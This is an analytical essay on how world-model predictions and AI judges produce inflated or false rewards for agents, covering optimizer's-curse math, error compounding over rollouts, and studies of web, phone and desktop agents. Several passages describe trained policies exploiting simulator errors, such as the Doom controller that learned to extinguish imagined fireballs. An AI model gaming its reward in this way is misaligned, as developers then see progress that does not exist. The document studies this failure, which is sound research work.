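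Adding the action to the prompt would help in some cases. If a phone agent taps at given coordinates, a judge with the current screen can check whether they fall on the button. A robot's motor commands are harder to use because, to tell from a list of arm movements whether a grip will hold, the judge would have to predict the physical result itself, acting as a second world model.

A judge may also treat detail as evidence. A sharp, complete picture resembles a record of something that happened, and nothing in it marks the parts that the generator made up. A generator's output can certainly be detailed without being accurate. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, even models that drew highly usable phone screens scored poorly for progress. Reka's *WorldModelGym* cites a similar finding from Physics-IQ, a benchmark of generated video, in which visual realism was largely uncorrelated with physical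 understanding. Neither result shows that realism raises a judge's score, so this explanation is mostly inferred.

*WorldReward* provides somewhat closer evidence. It introduces a benchmark for judges of video models that respond to camera movements. People compared pairs of generated videos for appearance and for how well they followed the commanded action. According to the model card for *WorldReward 9B*, GPT-5.5 agreed with people about appearance on 79.9% of the 760 pairs and about the action on 74.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them on 80.1% and 65.8%. Both judges were therefore better at judging how a video looks than whether it followed the command. This doesn't hold for every judge, since a smaller model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B, showed the opposite pattern, with 44.3% and 63.7%. A direct test would show judges the same false outcome at several levels of detail and check whether the score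 rises with the detail.

The experiment with fewer refinement steps isn't such a test. It lowered the image quality and kept the judge the same, but each policy chose its next action from the generated frames, so the poorer images could also have changed what the policy did.

The judge and the generator may also share a bias. If both have learned mostly from videos in which people and robots finish what they start, both will treat a lift as the likely result when a gripper closes near a cup. The generator then draws the lift, and the judge accepts it for the same reason. Some measurements support the claim about the generator, such as the optimism bias that Yang and colleagues found in *MiraBench*. The claim that the judge errs on the same cases is an inference. Testing it would require checking whether a judge's mistakes cluster on the actions that the generator gets wrong.

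Shared expectations would make repeated judgments less useful than they appear. Sharma and colleagues take a majority vote of five judgments when they evaluate a policy, and Scardecchia and Yang use three. Voting reduces random variation between answers, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and every vote is based on the same generated frames.

### Errors on real recordings, and what prediction adds

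Judges make mistakes even when the evidence is true. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the verdicts of 12 language-model judges with those of experts on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge called successful had failed.

Models have improved since then. Before using Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, on generated videos, Scardecchia and Yang tested it on 48 recordings of real robots, half of them successes and half failures. With a majority vote of three, it recognized all 24 successes but judged six of the 24 failures to be successes, an error that rewards a failed action. Because the sample is small, the true rate of false successes could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

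The harm from such a false-positive rate depends on how often the policy succeeds. In the balanced sample, 24 of the 30 positive verdicts (80%) were right. If a policy succeeds 20 times in 100, the same judge would accept the 20 successes and 20 of the 80 failures, so half of the rewards would be false. Policies often succeed this rarely early in training.

Judge errors can impair robot learning even when no world model is involved. *Better Reward Models for Robots* describes robots that learned to place a toy on a towel. They succeeded 75% of the time when a person had assigned the rewards, 50% with a specialized judge called RoboReward 8B, and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

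Judging a prediction combines these mistakes with the generator's. A simple model shows how, using four probabilities:

- h: the world model shows success although the action would fail.
- m: the world model shows failure although the action would succeed.
- t: the judge gives a reward when the video shows success.
- f: the judge gives a reward when the video shows failure.

An action that would really fail can earn a reward in two ways. The world model may show a success that the judge accepts, or it may correctly show a failure that the judge misreads. An action that would really succeed also has two routes to a reward:

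P(reward | action would fail) = h·t + (1 − h)·f

P(reward | action would succeed) = (1 − m)·t + m·f

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extent to which the reward separates good actions from bad ones:

(t − f) · (1 − h − m)

The first factor depends on the judge and the second on the world model. Suppose t = 1 and f = 0.25, as in the test of Claude Opus 5.5, and the world model wrongly predicts the outcome of one in five failing actions and one in five successful ones, so h = m = 0.2. A failing action then gets a reward 40% of the time instead of 25%, and a successful one 85% of the time instead of 100%. The separation falls from 0.75 to 0.45. With a perfect judge, f would be zero, but failing actions would still get a reward 20% of the time.

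The model assumes that the judge reacts only to whether the video shows success. If generated videos are harder to read than real ones, or if the prompt tells the judge to overlook artifacts, f could be higher than it was on real recordings. The judge might also accept false successes less often than true ones, which would make t smaller in the first equation than in the second and correct some of the generator's mistakes. But the judge can do this only if something distinguishes false successes from true ones, and a plausible but false prediction may contain no such sign.

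## How choosing and training on the scores enlarge the error

A score matters only when the system uses it to pick an action or train the agent, and both uses favour high scores. An action can score high because it is good or because the predicted outcome is better than the real one would be, and you can't tell which from the score alone. The scores the system acts on are therefore too high more often than its scores overall.

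### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a phone agent proposes three equally good taps. Each tap's score differs from the correct reward by a random error, which combines the judge error and the evidence error. These errors average zero, so any one score is unbiased. But the agent executes the tap with the highest score, and since the taps are equally good, that is the tap with the largest error in its favour.

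*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and take the one that looks best. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates have no bias.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with spread (standard deviation) σ, the winner among n equally good candidates has an expected excess of

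σ · n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from it falls below x. The factor Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other candidates have smaller errors than the winner. The formula gives 0.85σ for three candidates, 1.54σ for ten and 2.25σ for 50. If scores run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, an agent that chooses among ten taps executes one whose score is about 0.15 too high on average.

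The excess shrinks when some options really are better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are spaced at different distances. When the true values are equal, the excess is 0.85σ and the chance of picking the best option is 33%. When they are one σ apart, the excess is 0.54σ and the chance is 73%, and at three σ apart they are 0.07σ and 98%. The original paper gave an excess of only 0.22σ for a spacing of one σ, so the excess shrinks more slowly than it reported.

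*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the mixed case, in which candidates differ both in quality and in error:

expected excess = (1 − h²) · σ · κ + c

In this formula, σ is the spread of the scores themselves, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is the factor calculated above (0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten), and c is the average error that all candidates share. If half of the variance comes from real differences, so does half of the winner's lead over the average candidate. Choosing by score still helps, but by less than the winner's lead in score.

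Setting a minimum score can make the accepted scores less accurate when most proposals are bad. In an example from the same paper, a proposal would cause a loss of e, and its measurement has a normal error with standard deviation e. The proposal looks beneficial only if the error exceeds e, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53e, so the loss of e looks, on average, like a gain of 0.53e. An agent early in training faces a similar problem, because most of what it tries would fail.

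### Rare false successes

Normal errors don't describe the file example well. There the prediction is usually right, but occasionally it shows a finished task when the tap would achieve nothing. Suppose this happens in 5% of predictions for failing actions, independently for each candidate. If all n candidates would fail, the probability that at least one of them shows a false success is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

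The chance that an agent has at least one false success among the candidates it compares is 14% for three candidates, 40% for ten and 92% for 50. Yet a developer who tests predictions one at a time would find the world model right about failing actions 95% of the time.

The predictions for one decision come from the same model and start from the same screen, so their errors are probably not independent. If either all the candidates show a false success or none does, the probability of a false success stays at 5% however many candidates there are. Real systems presumably fall between this extreme and full independence.

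As with the judge's false positives, the harm depends on how many of the proposed actions would really succeed. If only one action in 100 would succeed, and the world model shows that success correctly but also shows success for 5% of the actions that would fail, it produces about five false successes for each true one.

Tasks with several steps worsen the problem, because the right action halfway through usually brings only partial progress, such as opening the correct menu. If the world model falsely predicts that another action will finish the task, that action will normally score higher, even if the model predicts the right action's outcome perfectly.

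### When the inflation is harmless

If the judge overscores every candidate by the same amount, the choice does not change. Nor does it change when the excess is unequal, provided the best candidate still scores highest. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments such as tests of two versions of a web page, points out that the loss from a choice depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value. A constant excess also has no effect in training methods that compare several rollouts of the same task, such as World-Gymnast, because a constant added to every reward in the group cancels out.

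A constant error can cause harm when the system uses the score for anything other than a comparison. For example, a developer might let an agent confirm a payment only if the score exceeds 0.8. If every score is 0.2 too high, an action that deserves 0.65 gets 0.85, and the agent confirms the payment. A constant error can also affect comparisons near the top of the scale. Because scores stop at 1, actions that deserve 0.85 and 0.95 would both get 1, and the system could no longer use their scores to rank them.

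World models don't seem to overrate all actions equally. In the LIBERO comparison by Quevedo and colleagues, the errors raised the erratic policies' scores relative to the unaltered policy's.

### From choosing to training

An agent that uses the scores only to choose among actions draws its candidates from the same policy every time, so the world model's errors fall on them more or less by chance. Training on the scores changes the policy so that each update makes highly scored actions more frequent. The next batch of rollouts then contains more of the actions that scored too high because of the world model's errors, so the errors no longer average out, even before the agent selects an action.

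In a simple example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time, and the world model predicts this correctly. Action B never succeeds, but the world model always predicts that it will. The agent initially picks B 5% of the time. In each round of training, it practises in the world model and then imitates only the rollouts that ended in predicted success. Because B succeeds twice as often as A in the world model, the odds of the agent picking B over A double every round.

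| Rounds of training | Share of action B | Imagined success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 63% | 81% | 19% |
| 10 | 98% | 99% | 1% |

After ten rounds, the world model is still right about A and wrong about B, but the agent now spends nearly all its time on B. The excess reward equals the share of B, so it rises from 5 to 98 percentage points. A developer who watched only the imagined results would see steady improvement.

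If the agent practised in the real environment, B would fail and training would make it rarer. In imagination, nothing contradicts the false prediction. Hallucinated failures persist because they lead the agent to give up a good action, and it then produces few further rollouts that might show the action works. The example is extreme, since world models in practice are rarely wrong about an action every time, but *WoVR* reports that robot policies do exploit model errors.

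An accuracy test before training gives little warning. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which past data cover all the available treatments evenly and a straight line fits the outcomes with an average error as small as one likes. The line rises throughout, so the model picks the treatment at the very end of the range, where the real outcome is zero and none of the promised gain occurs. Testing on held-back data doesn't reveal the problem, because those data are also spread evenly over the treatments, while the optimizer selects the one treatment where the model fails badly.

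### The learned game of Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of this. Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. They recorded 10,000 games played by an agent making random moves. On these recordings, they trained an encoder to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the predicted game. An evolutionary algorithm varied the controller's parameters and kept the variants that survived longest.

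The reward was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. In the imagined game, the world model predicted when the player died, and the system counted the steps until then, without a separate judge. So the judge error was practically zero, and almost all of the excess was evidence error.

In early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts. It could also move in ways that extinguished fireballs as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller received the recurrent network's hidden state as input, which gave it access to the imagined game's internal memory and made these tricks easier to find. A phone agent that sees only predicted screens lacks this access, so it may find exploits more slowly.

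A person watching the decoded frames might have noticed a fireball vanishing, which is a visibly impossible prediction. The step counter couldn't.

To make exploitation harder, Ha and Schmidhuber varied the temperature, a setting for how much randomness the world model puts into its predictions. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in 100 rounds of the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
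|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the learned game. That score was nearly 11 times its score in the real game, which was slightly below that of random moves. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one, because the added randomness made the learned game harder. Its average real score of 1,092 was well above the 750 that counts as solving the task. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less.

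A developer also couldn't have set the temperature from the imagined scores alone, because the controller with the highest imagined score did worst in the real game. Comparing imagined scores across temperatures is a little unfair, since each temperature amounts to a different game, but a developer without access to the real game would have had only those scores to go by.

The row for 0.10 is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At that temperature the world model almost never switched from a scene without fireballs to one with them, so no matter what the controller did, the monsters failed to shoot. Nearly every policy got close to the maximum, so the controller had nothing to learn from. This is the ceiling problem again, because the world model overrated all policies so much that the differences between them disappeared. The fireball tricks are better evidence that a controller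 can seek out errors, but Ha and Schmidhuber describe them without giving counts.

### How state error becomes reward error over a rollout

In Doom, one wrong prediction could spare the player for many steps. A general calculation of how errors in the predicted states pass into the reward appears in Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*. Their main subject is environments that a model represents as a network of agents, tools and skills, but an appendix treats world models in general. Let sₖ be the true state after k steps, ŝₖ the predicted one and eₖ the distance between them. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

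- From any state and for any action, a single prediction is off by at most ε.
- When two starting states differ, the world model's predictions from them differ by at most L times as much.
- On a true state, the judge's score is off by at most δ.
- When two states differ, the judge's scores for them differ by at most K times as much.

A function with a limit like L or K is "Lipschitz continuous". The calculation also assumes that the same fixed sequence of actions runs in both the real environment and the world model.

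The error after one more step has two sources. The world model starts from ŝₖ instead of sₖ, which contributes at most L·eₖ, and it makes a new error of at most ε:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

If the rollout starts from a real state, e₀ is zero, and applying this inequality repeatedly gives

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the bound stays below ε/(1 − L). When L equals 1, the bound is kε, which grows linearly with k. When L is above 1, the bound grows geometrically. With ε = 0.01, the bound after 20 steps is 0.20 for L = 1 and 1.87 for L = 1.2.

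The judge then scores ŝₖ. Its score differs from its own score for the true state by at most K·eₖ, and that score is itself off by at most δ:

reward error at step k ≤ K·eₖ + δ

This splits the error much as the formula J(ŝ) − R(s') did earlier, except that δ here is the judge's error on true states, which developers can measure on real recordings.

Adding up the rewards over H steps, with L = 1 and equal weight on every step, gives

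total reward error ≤ K·ε·H(H − 1)/2 + δ·H

The judge's part of the bound grows in proportion to the rollout's length, while the world model's part grows roughly with the square of the length. With K = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.65 for ten steps (0.45 from the world model and 0.20 from the judge) and 2.3 for 20 steps (1.9 and 0.4). If the system rewards only the final state, errors do not add up across rewards, and for L = 1 the bound grows only in proportion to the length.

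If every plan's predicted total is within B of its true total, an agent that picks the plan with the highest prediction can end up with a true total as much as 2B below the best plan's, because it may overrate the plan it picks by B and underrate the best plan by B. Song and Cai's planning bound contains this factor of two.

These assumptions are hard to meet for the systems described here. ε has to cover the worst error anywhere, including in states that the agent reaches only after training. A developer can measure the average error on recorded actions, but if that average replaces ε, the bound no longer holds once the policy changes, as the example with actions A and B illustrates. The assumption about K fails for a judge that answers yes or no, because at some point even a tiny change in the state moves its score from 0 to 1. The bound also limits only the size of the reward's error,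 so it doesn't show whether the reward is too high or too low.

Errors also don't have to grow as rollouts get longer. In Song and Cai's tests on networks with fixed connections, most of the world models had smaller errors after 32 steps than after one. Only the simplest graph model performed badly, with an error that roughly doubled. But on every type of network, an agent planning 32 steps ahead lost substantially more through its choices than one planning a single step ahead.

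### Training on imagined web pages

The web agent in *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) faces all these problems at once. Its world model is GPT-oss-120b, an openly available language model that Ding and colleagues trained further on recorded web sessions. Given a page as structured text and an action, the world model describes what will change and then writes out the next page. The agent, a much smaller language model, practises on these pages for up to five steps at a time.

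At the end of each imagined session, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it appears to have completed the task and 0 if not. Ding and colleagues call this "model-based self-assessment" and describe the world model as supplying both the pages and the feedback. No real website confirms that the task is done. The world model's prompt also includes the user's objective, which is one of the possible sources of optimism described earlier.

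Ding and colleagues replace half of the imagined sessions, at random, with recordings of successful sessions on real websites. The world model didn't generate these recordings, so the successes in them really happened. Agents trained only on imagined sessions tended to do worse than the baseline, which had only learned to imitate recordings. With about 40% real sessions, the agent did much better than the baseline, and adding more brought little further gain. The agent had already learned from the same collection of recordings before this training began, so the improvement didn't come just from seeing them for the first time.

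However, the recordings do not expose false successes, because they show what expert actions lead to, not what the agent's own actions would have led to. But they can weaken the effect of a false success, since the training method reinforces a session according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Suppose the agent produces eight imagined sessions, one a false success and seven failures. The average reward is 0.125, so the false success exceeds it by 0.875. If expert successes replace four of the failures, the average rises to 0.625 and the false success exceeds it by only 0.375. Training still makes the mistaken actions more likely, but less strongly, and it also reinforces the four expert sessions.

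Short sessions also limit the damage. Performance was best when the imagined sessions lasted four to five steps. Ding and colleagues attribute the worse results of longer sessions to accumulating errors, which their accuracy figures make plausible. When an action changed only part of a page, the world model's description of the change matched the real one 97% of the time. About 36% of actions led to a different page, and GPT-5, as judge, found 12% of those predictions completely wrong. Together these figures imply a failed prediction in roughly 6% of steps. If failures were independent, 28% of five-step sessions and 47% of ten-step sessions would contain at least one. The true figures could be higher, because each measured prediction started from a real page rather than an imagined one. Many of these failures would not create a false success, so the percentages are not rates of reward hallucination.

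The trained agent did well outside its world model. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, it completed 31.0%, compared with 15.8% for the original agent and 26.7% for the best competing method. On live websites it succeeded on 38.7% of tasks, compared with 28.9% for the original agent, though the trained agent's rate is 35.4% in another of the paper's comparisons. The imagined rewards must therefore have been informative enough to learn from, at least when combined with real sessions.

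To test how much the results depended on the world model, Ding and colleagues repeated the agent's training using GPT-oss-120b as the world model without first training it on web sessions. They kept everything else the same. Success on WebArena fell from 31.0% to 20.9%, and on live websites from 35.4% to 28.6%, about where the agent had started.

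## Phone and computer agents guided by predicted screens

Ding and colleagues used imagined pages to train a web agent. Phone agents more often use predictions to choose the next tap. Xu and colleagues studied that use and published their judge's full instructions and its scores for several individual decisions, which show how it treats doubtful predictions.

### Four kinds of preview

At each step of a live task, the agent proposes three actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and Gemini 3-Flash scores them. The system executes the highest-scoring action. The tasks come from AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in working Android apps. A program checks the phone's state at the end of each task, so the success rates don't depend on a judge.

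Xu and colleagues trained world models to produce four kinds of preview of the next screen. "Delta text" describes only what will change, and "full text" describes the whole screen. The third kind is a picture rendered from code that the model writes, as in Code2World. The fourth is a picture generated directly by diffusion, which gradually removes noise from an image. The diffusion model took about a minute and a half per prediction and often garbled the words on the screen. The published live results cover only the other three kinds.

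The written previews vary a lot in accuracy. When a Gemini model rated them on a scale of 1 to 5, the eight-billion-parameter world model's previews averaged 4.26 for delta text and 2.66 for full text.

The judge receives the preview, the goal, the earlier actions, the proposed action with a short explanation, and a list of elements on the current screen. This judge could therefore check where a tap lands.

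### Three prompts for one judge

Each kind of preview comes with its own prompt:

| | Delta text | Full text | Rendered screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the action advance the task? | Does the action advance the task? | Is the action on the right track? |
| If the preview looks unreliable | Lower the confidence | Lower the confidence, and prefer "invalid" if the doubt prevents a judgment of progress | Consider its reliability, and treat unreasonable elements as a likely failure |
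| If the preview looks detailed or plausible | Give no reward for that alone | Give no reward for that alone | No rule |
| Answer | Reason, "valid" or "invalid", confidence from 0 to 1 | Same | Same |

The rendered-screen rule is ambiguous. Under it, unreasonable elements likely indicate "a failure", which could mean that the world model failed or that the action would fail. A judge that reads it the second way will penalize a good tap if the world model draws the result badly.

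The published scores run from −1.0 to 0.9, which suggests that the system uses the confidence as the size of the score and makes it negative when the verdict is "invalid". If so, lowering the confidence moves any score towards zero. A doubtful success might drop from 0.9 to 0.3, but it would still beat the right action if a false preview had earned the right action −0.8. A hesitant "invalid" at −0.2 would outrank a firm one at −0.9. The two text prompts also reserve confidences of 0.1 to 0.3 for actions that are unlikely to help, so a judge that considers an action useless could answer "invalid, 0.2" and give it only a mild penalty.

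Lower confidence can reduce an undeserved reward, and an "invalid" verdict can remove it. In the file example, neither would happen unless the judge checked where the tap landed.

### Gains and losses on live tasks

The table gives the percentage of AndroidWorld tasks that each agent completed. M3A is a simple framework in which the agent reacts to the current screen. Mobile-Agent-v3.5 adds planning and reflection.

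| Agent | No preview | Delta text | Full text | Rendered screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, M3A | 40.08 | 44.61 | 39.01 | 40.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, M3A | 50.86 | 53.23 | 52.16 | 49.57 |
| Gemini 3-Flash, M3A | 50.57 | 66.59 | 67.89 | 53.44 |
| GPT-5.4, M3A | 56.03 | 63.79 | 60.34 | 58.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | 57.18 | 55.17 | 51.94 | 51.07 |

Each task is worth about 0.86 percentage points, so delta text helped Gemini 3-Flash complete about 19 more tasks, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the stronger framework, Qwen3-VL-8B completed about two fewer tasks with delta text and seven fewer with rendered screens. Xu and colleagues report no error bars, citing the cost of repeated runs, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

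Rendered screens did worst on the hard tasks. Gemini 3-Flash's success rate on these fell from 24.56% without previews to 10.53% with rendered screens, although delta text raised it to 35.53%. The percentages are consistent with a total of 19 hard tasks, so the fall is fewer than three tasks. But rendered screens also lowered the other four agents' success rates on hard tasks, by between 3.5 and 6.1 points. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to typing and editing text, where the rendered previews were often wrong.

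Delta-text previews also made the Gemini agent use about 46 times as many tokens per task and take more than three times as long. With rendered screens, it used about 175 times as many tokens and took nine times as long.

It isn't clear how much of the 16-point gain comes from the predictions. The baseline agent has neither the judge nor the previews, so the comparison also includes the benefit of a capable model choosing among three proposals. Gemini 3-Flash did best with full text, the less accurate of the two written formats, which hints that the judge contributed a good deal. In a separate test on recorded phone tasks, Xu and colleagues had a Gemini model judge Qwen3-VL-8B's proposals in place of Qwen3-VL-8B itself. Accuracy rose from 56.47% to 59.73% with full text and from 58.18% to 61.07% with rendered screens.

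### When the judge overrates waiting

The tests on recorded tasks give the clearest sign of inflated scores. They compare the agent's choice with the recorded action, first by type (such as click, scroll or wait) and then in full, including where to click. Gemini 3-Flash chose the recorded type 77.21% of the time without previews, 64.15% with delta text and 66.75% with full text. Xu and colleagues report that the judge tended to give "wait" high scores when it worked from text. On the same steps, delta text raised accuracy on the full action from 46.39% to 52.84%, because the judge also corrected many misplaced clicks.

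An inflated score for waiting could come from a preview that wrongly showed a page as loaded, or from a judge that overrated a correct preview. Xu and colleagues don't separate the two. Waiting may also have been reasonable in some cases, even though the person in the recording did something else.

Rendered screens did much better here, reaching 81.68% on action type and 71.63% on the full action. The full-action score equals the share of steps where at least one of the three proposals was right, to two decimals in each of the three task groups, so the judge would have had to pick a right action every time one was available. This result needs replication, especially since the diffusion pictures reached only 55.15%. On the live tasks, rendered screens helped the same agent far less than text did. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to unfamiliar apps, where they found written predictions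 more robust.

Accuracy on recorded tasks kept rising with rendered screens up to 16 proposals, the most that Xu and colleagues tried, although more proposals would be expected to give false successes more chances to be chosen. With written previews, more proposals helped only to a limited extent because the descriptions became harder to tell apart. In another test, the world model previewed every element on the screen, about 35 on average, before the agent proposed anything. Qwen3-VL-8B then chose the recorded action 70.39% of the time with rendered screens, compared with 58.18% when it judged only its own proposals. The larger set of options probably helped because it included the right action more often, which outweighed any increase in false successes being chosen. But this test used about 11 times as many tokens, and a wrong choice on a recorded task does not affect later steps.

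### Opposite scores for the same tap

In the file-moving case, the agent had to dismiss an "Open with" dialog that had appeared by accident. Two of its three proposals were the same tap at coordinates 920, 79. For one copy, the world model predicted that the dialog would stay open. The judge concluded that the tap would hit a search button in the background, called it a "regression in task progress" and scored it −0.8. For the other copy, the world model correctly predicted that the dialog would close, and the judge scored the tap 0.9 as the most direct way to dismiss it.

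The phone, the goal and the tap were the same, so the entire difference of 1.7 comes from the previews and how the judge evaluated them. A dialog can realistically stay open after a badly aimed tap, so a rule against unrealistic screens would not have exposed the false preview. Comparing the two previews could have exposed it, because they contradicted each other, but the judge scored each proposal separately.

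Since the highest score wins, the second copy would have got the tap chosen unless the remaining proposal scored above 0.9. The same rule makes a useless tap more likely to be chosen when an agent proposes it several times, because one false success is enough. Smaller agents do repeat proposals. In one published case, Qwen3-VL-8B proposed clicking the same element three times, each time with a different explanation.

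In a second case, the agent had to click one button several times in a row. The world model predicted no change on the screen, so the judge treated the agent as stuck in a loop and scored the correct click −0.8 or −1.0. Xu and colleagues call this "verification pollution" and blame it for the losses in the stronger framework. The agent in that framework often had the right action already, so a false preview could only make things worse.

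Both cases are hallucinated failures. There is less evidence for inflated scores on live tasks. In a file-renaming task, the rendered previews for all three proposals showed garbled names, with old and new text run together. Xu and colleagues say that such previews give the judge false signals of progress and lower the correct action's ranking, but they report no scores for this case. The rule about unreasonable elements would help little here because it would count against all three proposals equally.

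Xu and colleagues also write that the judge, Gemini 3-Flash, often understands phones better than the world model does and assesses actions "without being misled by the flawed predictions". Yet they report that false predictions directly mislead it into rejecting correct actions. These claims are hard to reconcile, though both may be true of different predictions. A judge with knowledge of Android can reject a nonsensical screen and still accept a false one that looks ordinary. Xu and colleagues don't count how often each happens, so their cases don't show how reliable the judge is.

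Their experiments also do not show whether the warnings in the prompts help. Each kind of preview has its own prompt, so comparing delta text with rendered screens changes both the evidence and the rules. Isolating the effect of a rule would require giving the same judge the same previews with and without the sentence that states it, and none of the reported comparisons does this.

### How much the prediction adds to the judge

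Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, set out to separate the contribution of the previews from that of the judge. They define the "decision value" of a world model as the improvement its predictions bring to an evaluator that already scores actions well without them:

decision value = M(evaluator with predictions) − M(evaluator without predictions)

M is any measure of good choices, such as the share of correct actions. The two evaluators are trained the same way and differ only in whether they see the predicted screen.

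The first experiment used judges with no special training and 3,000 recorded phone steps. An agent proposed up to three actions per step, and Code2World predicted the resulting screens. The agent's top choice matched the recorded action in 43.8% of steps, and at least one proposal matched in 56.1%. The match rate rose by 2.5 points when Claude Opus 4.8 chose from the predicted screens and by 1.7 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. It fell by 1.4 points when the agent judged its own proposals. The 95% confidence intervals for all three changes exclude zero.

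The net gain is small because harmful switches cancelled out most of the helpful ones. Opus 4.8 overrode the agent's first choice in 797 of the 3,000 steps, and 366 of these switches changed whether the action matched. A net gain of 2.5 points is about 75 steps, so roughly 220 switches corrected a mismatch and 145 replaced a matching action with a wrong one. Tang and colleagues could tell helpful switches from harmful ones fairly well in hindsight by comparing the predicted screens with the recorded next screen (AUROC of about 0.75 for Opus 4.8). No signal available before the action, including the world model's own confidence, exceeded 0.60 for either Claude model.

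They then trained an evaluator called Direct Action Ranking, or DAR, to recognize actions that match recordings. It receives the goal, the current screen and the proposed action, but no predicted screens. It raised the match rate from 43.8% to 50.1%. A second version, trained the same way, also received the predicted screens. In two separate sets of proposals, adding them changed the AUROC by −0.0003 and +0.0005, with 95% intervals inside ±0.004. This world model's predictions did not detectably help this evaluator rank actions.

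Tang and colleagues measured decision value only on recordings, and an action that differs from the recording can still be good. A trained evaluator may also learn the habits of the people who made the recordings without learning what an action would do. To see whether DAR's advantage carried over, they ran 116 AndroidWorld tasks three times with each of three agents. The table shows the percentage completed, with Code2World supplying the previews:

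| Agent | Agent's favourite action | Previews, separate judge | Previews, agent as judge | DAR, no previews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1 | 25.3 | 23.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8 | 42.2 | 40.8 | 46.6 |

DAR was better than both preview methods for every agent, though one difference was barely significant. This comparison is less even than the one on recordings, because DAR was trained on more than 26,000 examples and the judges were only prompted. On 14 Korean apps that were not in DAR's training data, DAR ranked the proposals better than the agent's own confidence did, while every method that used previews ranked them worse.

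Previews outperformed DAR in one case. On simple web tasks from the MiniWob benchmark, previews with a separate judge raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 28.5% to 38.9%, while DAR reached 32.0%. For the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the same preview method lowered the success rate from 43.5% to 40.8%.

Some cases resemble the ones from Xu and colleagues. In a task on the education app Coursera, equivalent clicks received different scores because their predicted screens differed. Tang and colleagues also list 12 steps on which the agent's top choice, the preview method's choice and DAR's choice all differed, and only DAR's matched the recording. The judge had scored the preview method's wrong choices between 0.70 and 0.95. Five of those choices reopened an app instead of continuing inside it, such as opening Google Play Books when the recorded action was to scroll down. A predicted screen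 showing the right app may look like progress even if the agent was already in that app. The list contains only steps where the preview method missed the recorded action, so it doesn't show how common such scores are, and some of the scores may be judge errors.

### Replacing predictions with real screenshots

If false previews were the main obstacle, true ones should help a lot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on desktop computers in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*. They ran each task in a virtual machine so that they could save its state, try an action, record the resulting screen and restore the saved state. The judge could then compare three proposed actions by their real outcomes. In completed tasks, fewer than 1% of the recorded screens differed from those in the live run, mostly because advertisements and colours changed.

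They also varied whether the agent and the judge had a tutorial for the task. People had checked some tutorials by following them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the rest after searching the web. The table shows the percentage of 360 everyday tasks completed within 50 steps, with Qwen3-VL-32B as both agent and judge. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| What the judge sees of the future | With tutorial | Without tutorial |
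|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.4 ± 3.6 | 47.4 ± 1.3 |
| Text prediction, one step ahead | 54.0 ± 0.1 | 48.2 ± 3.5 |
| Text predictions, two steps ahead | 51.5 ± 1.0 | 49.4 ± 2.5 |
| Real screenshot, one step ahead | 57.5 ± 1.8 | 46.8 ± 1.4 |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 57.7 ± 1.0 | 50.6 ± 0.8 |

With a tutorial, the real screenshots made almost no difference. Without one, looking one step ahead did not help, and looking two steps ahead added about three points. With a limit of 15 steps per task, looking two steps ahead added about four points. The tutorials added ten points for an agent with a judge and no previews.

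Real screenshots leave almost no evidence error, but the remaining judge error was large. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to sort 2,116 failed runs by cause. The most common cause was that the agent and judge misunderstood whether the task was complete. In some runs, they ended the task early because they mistook an unfinished state for a finished one. The next most common cause was that the judge failed to recognize progress, for example by choosing an action again after it had failed.

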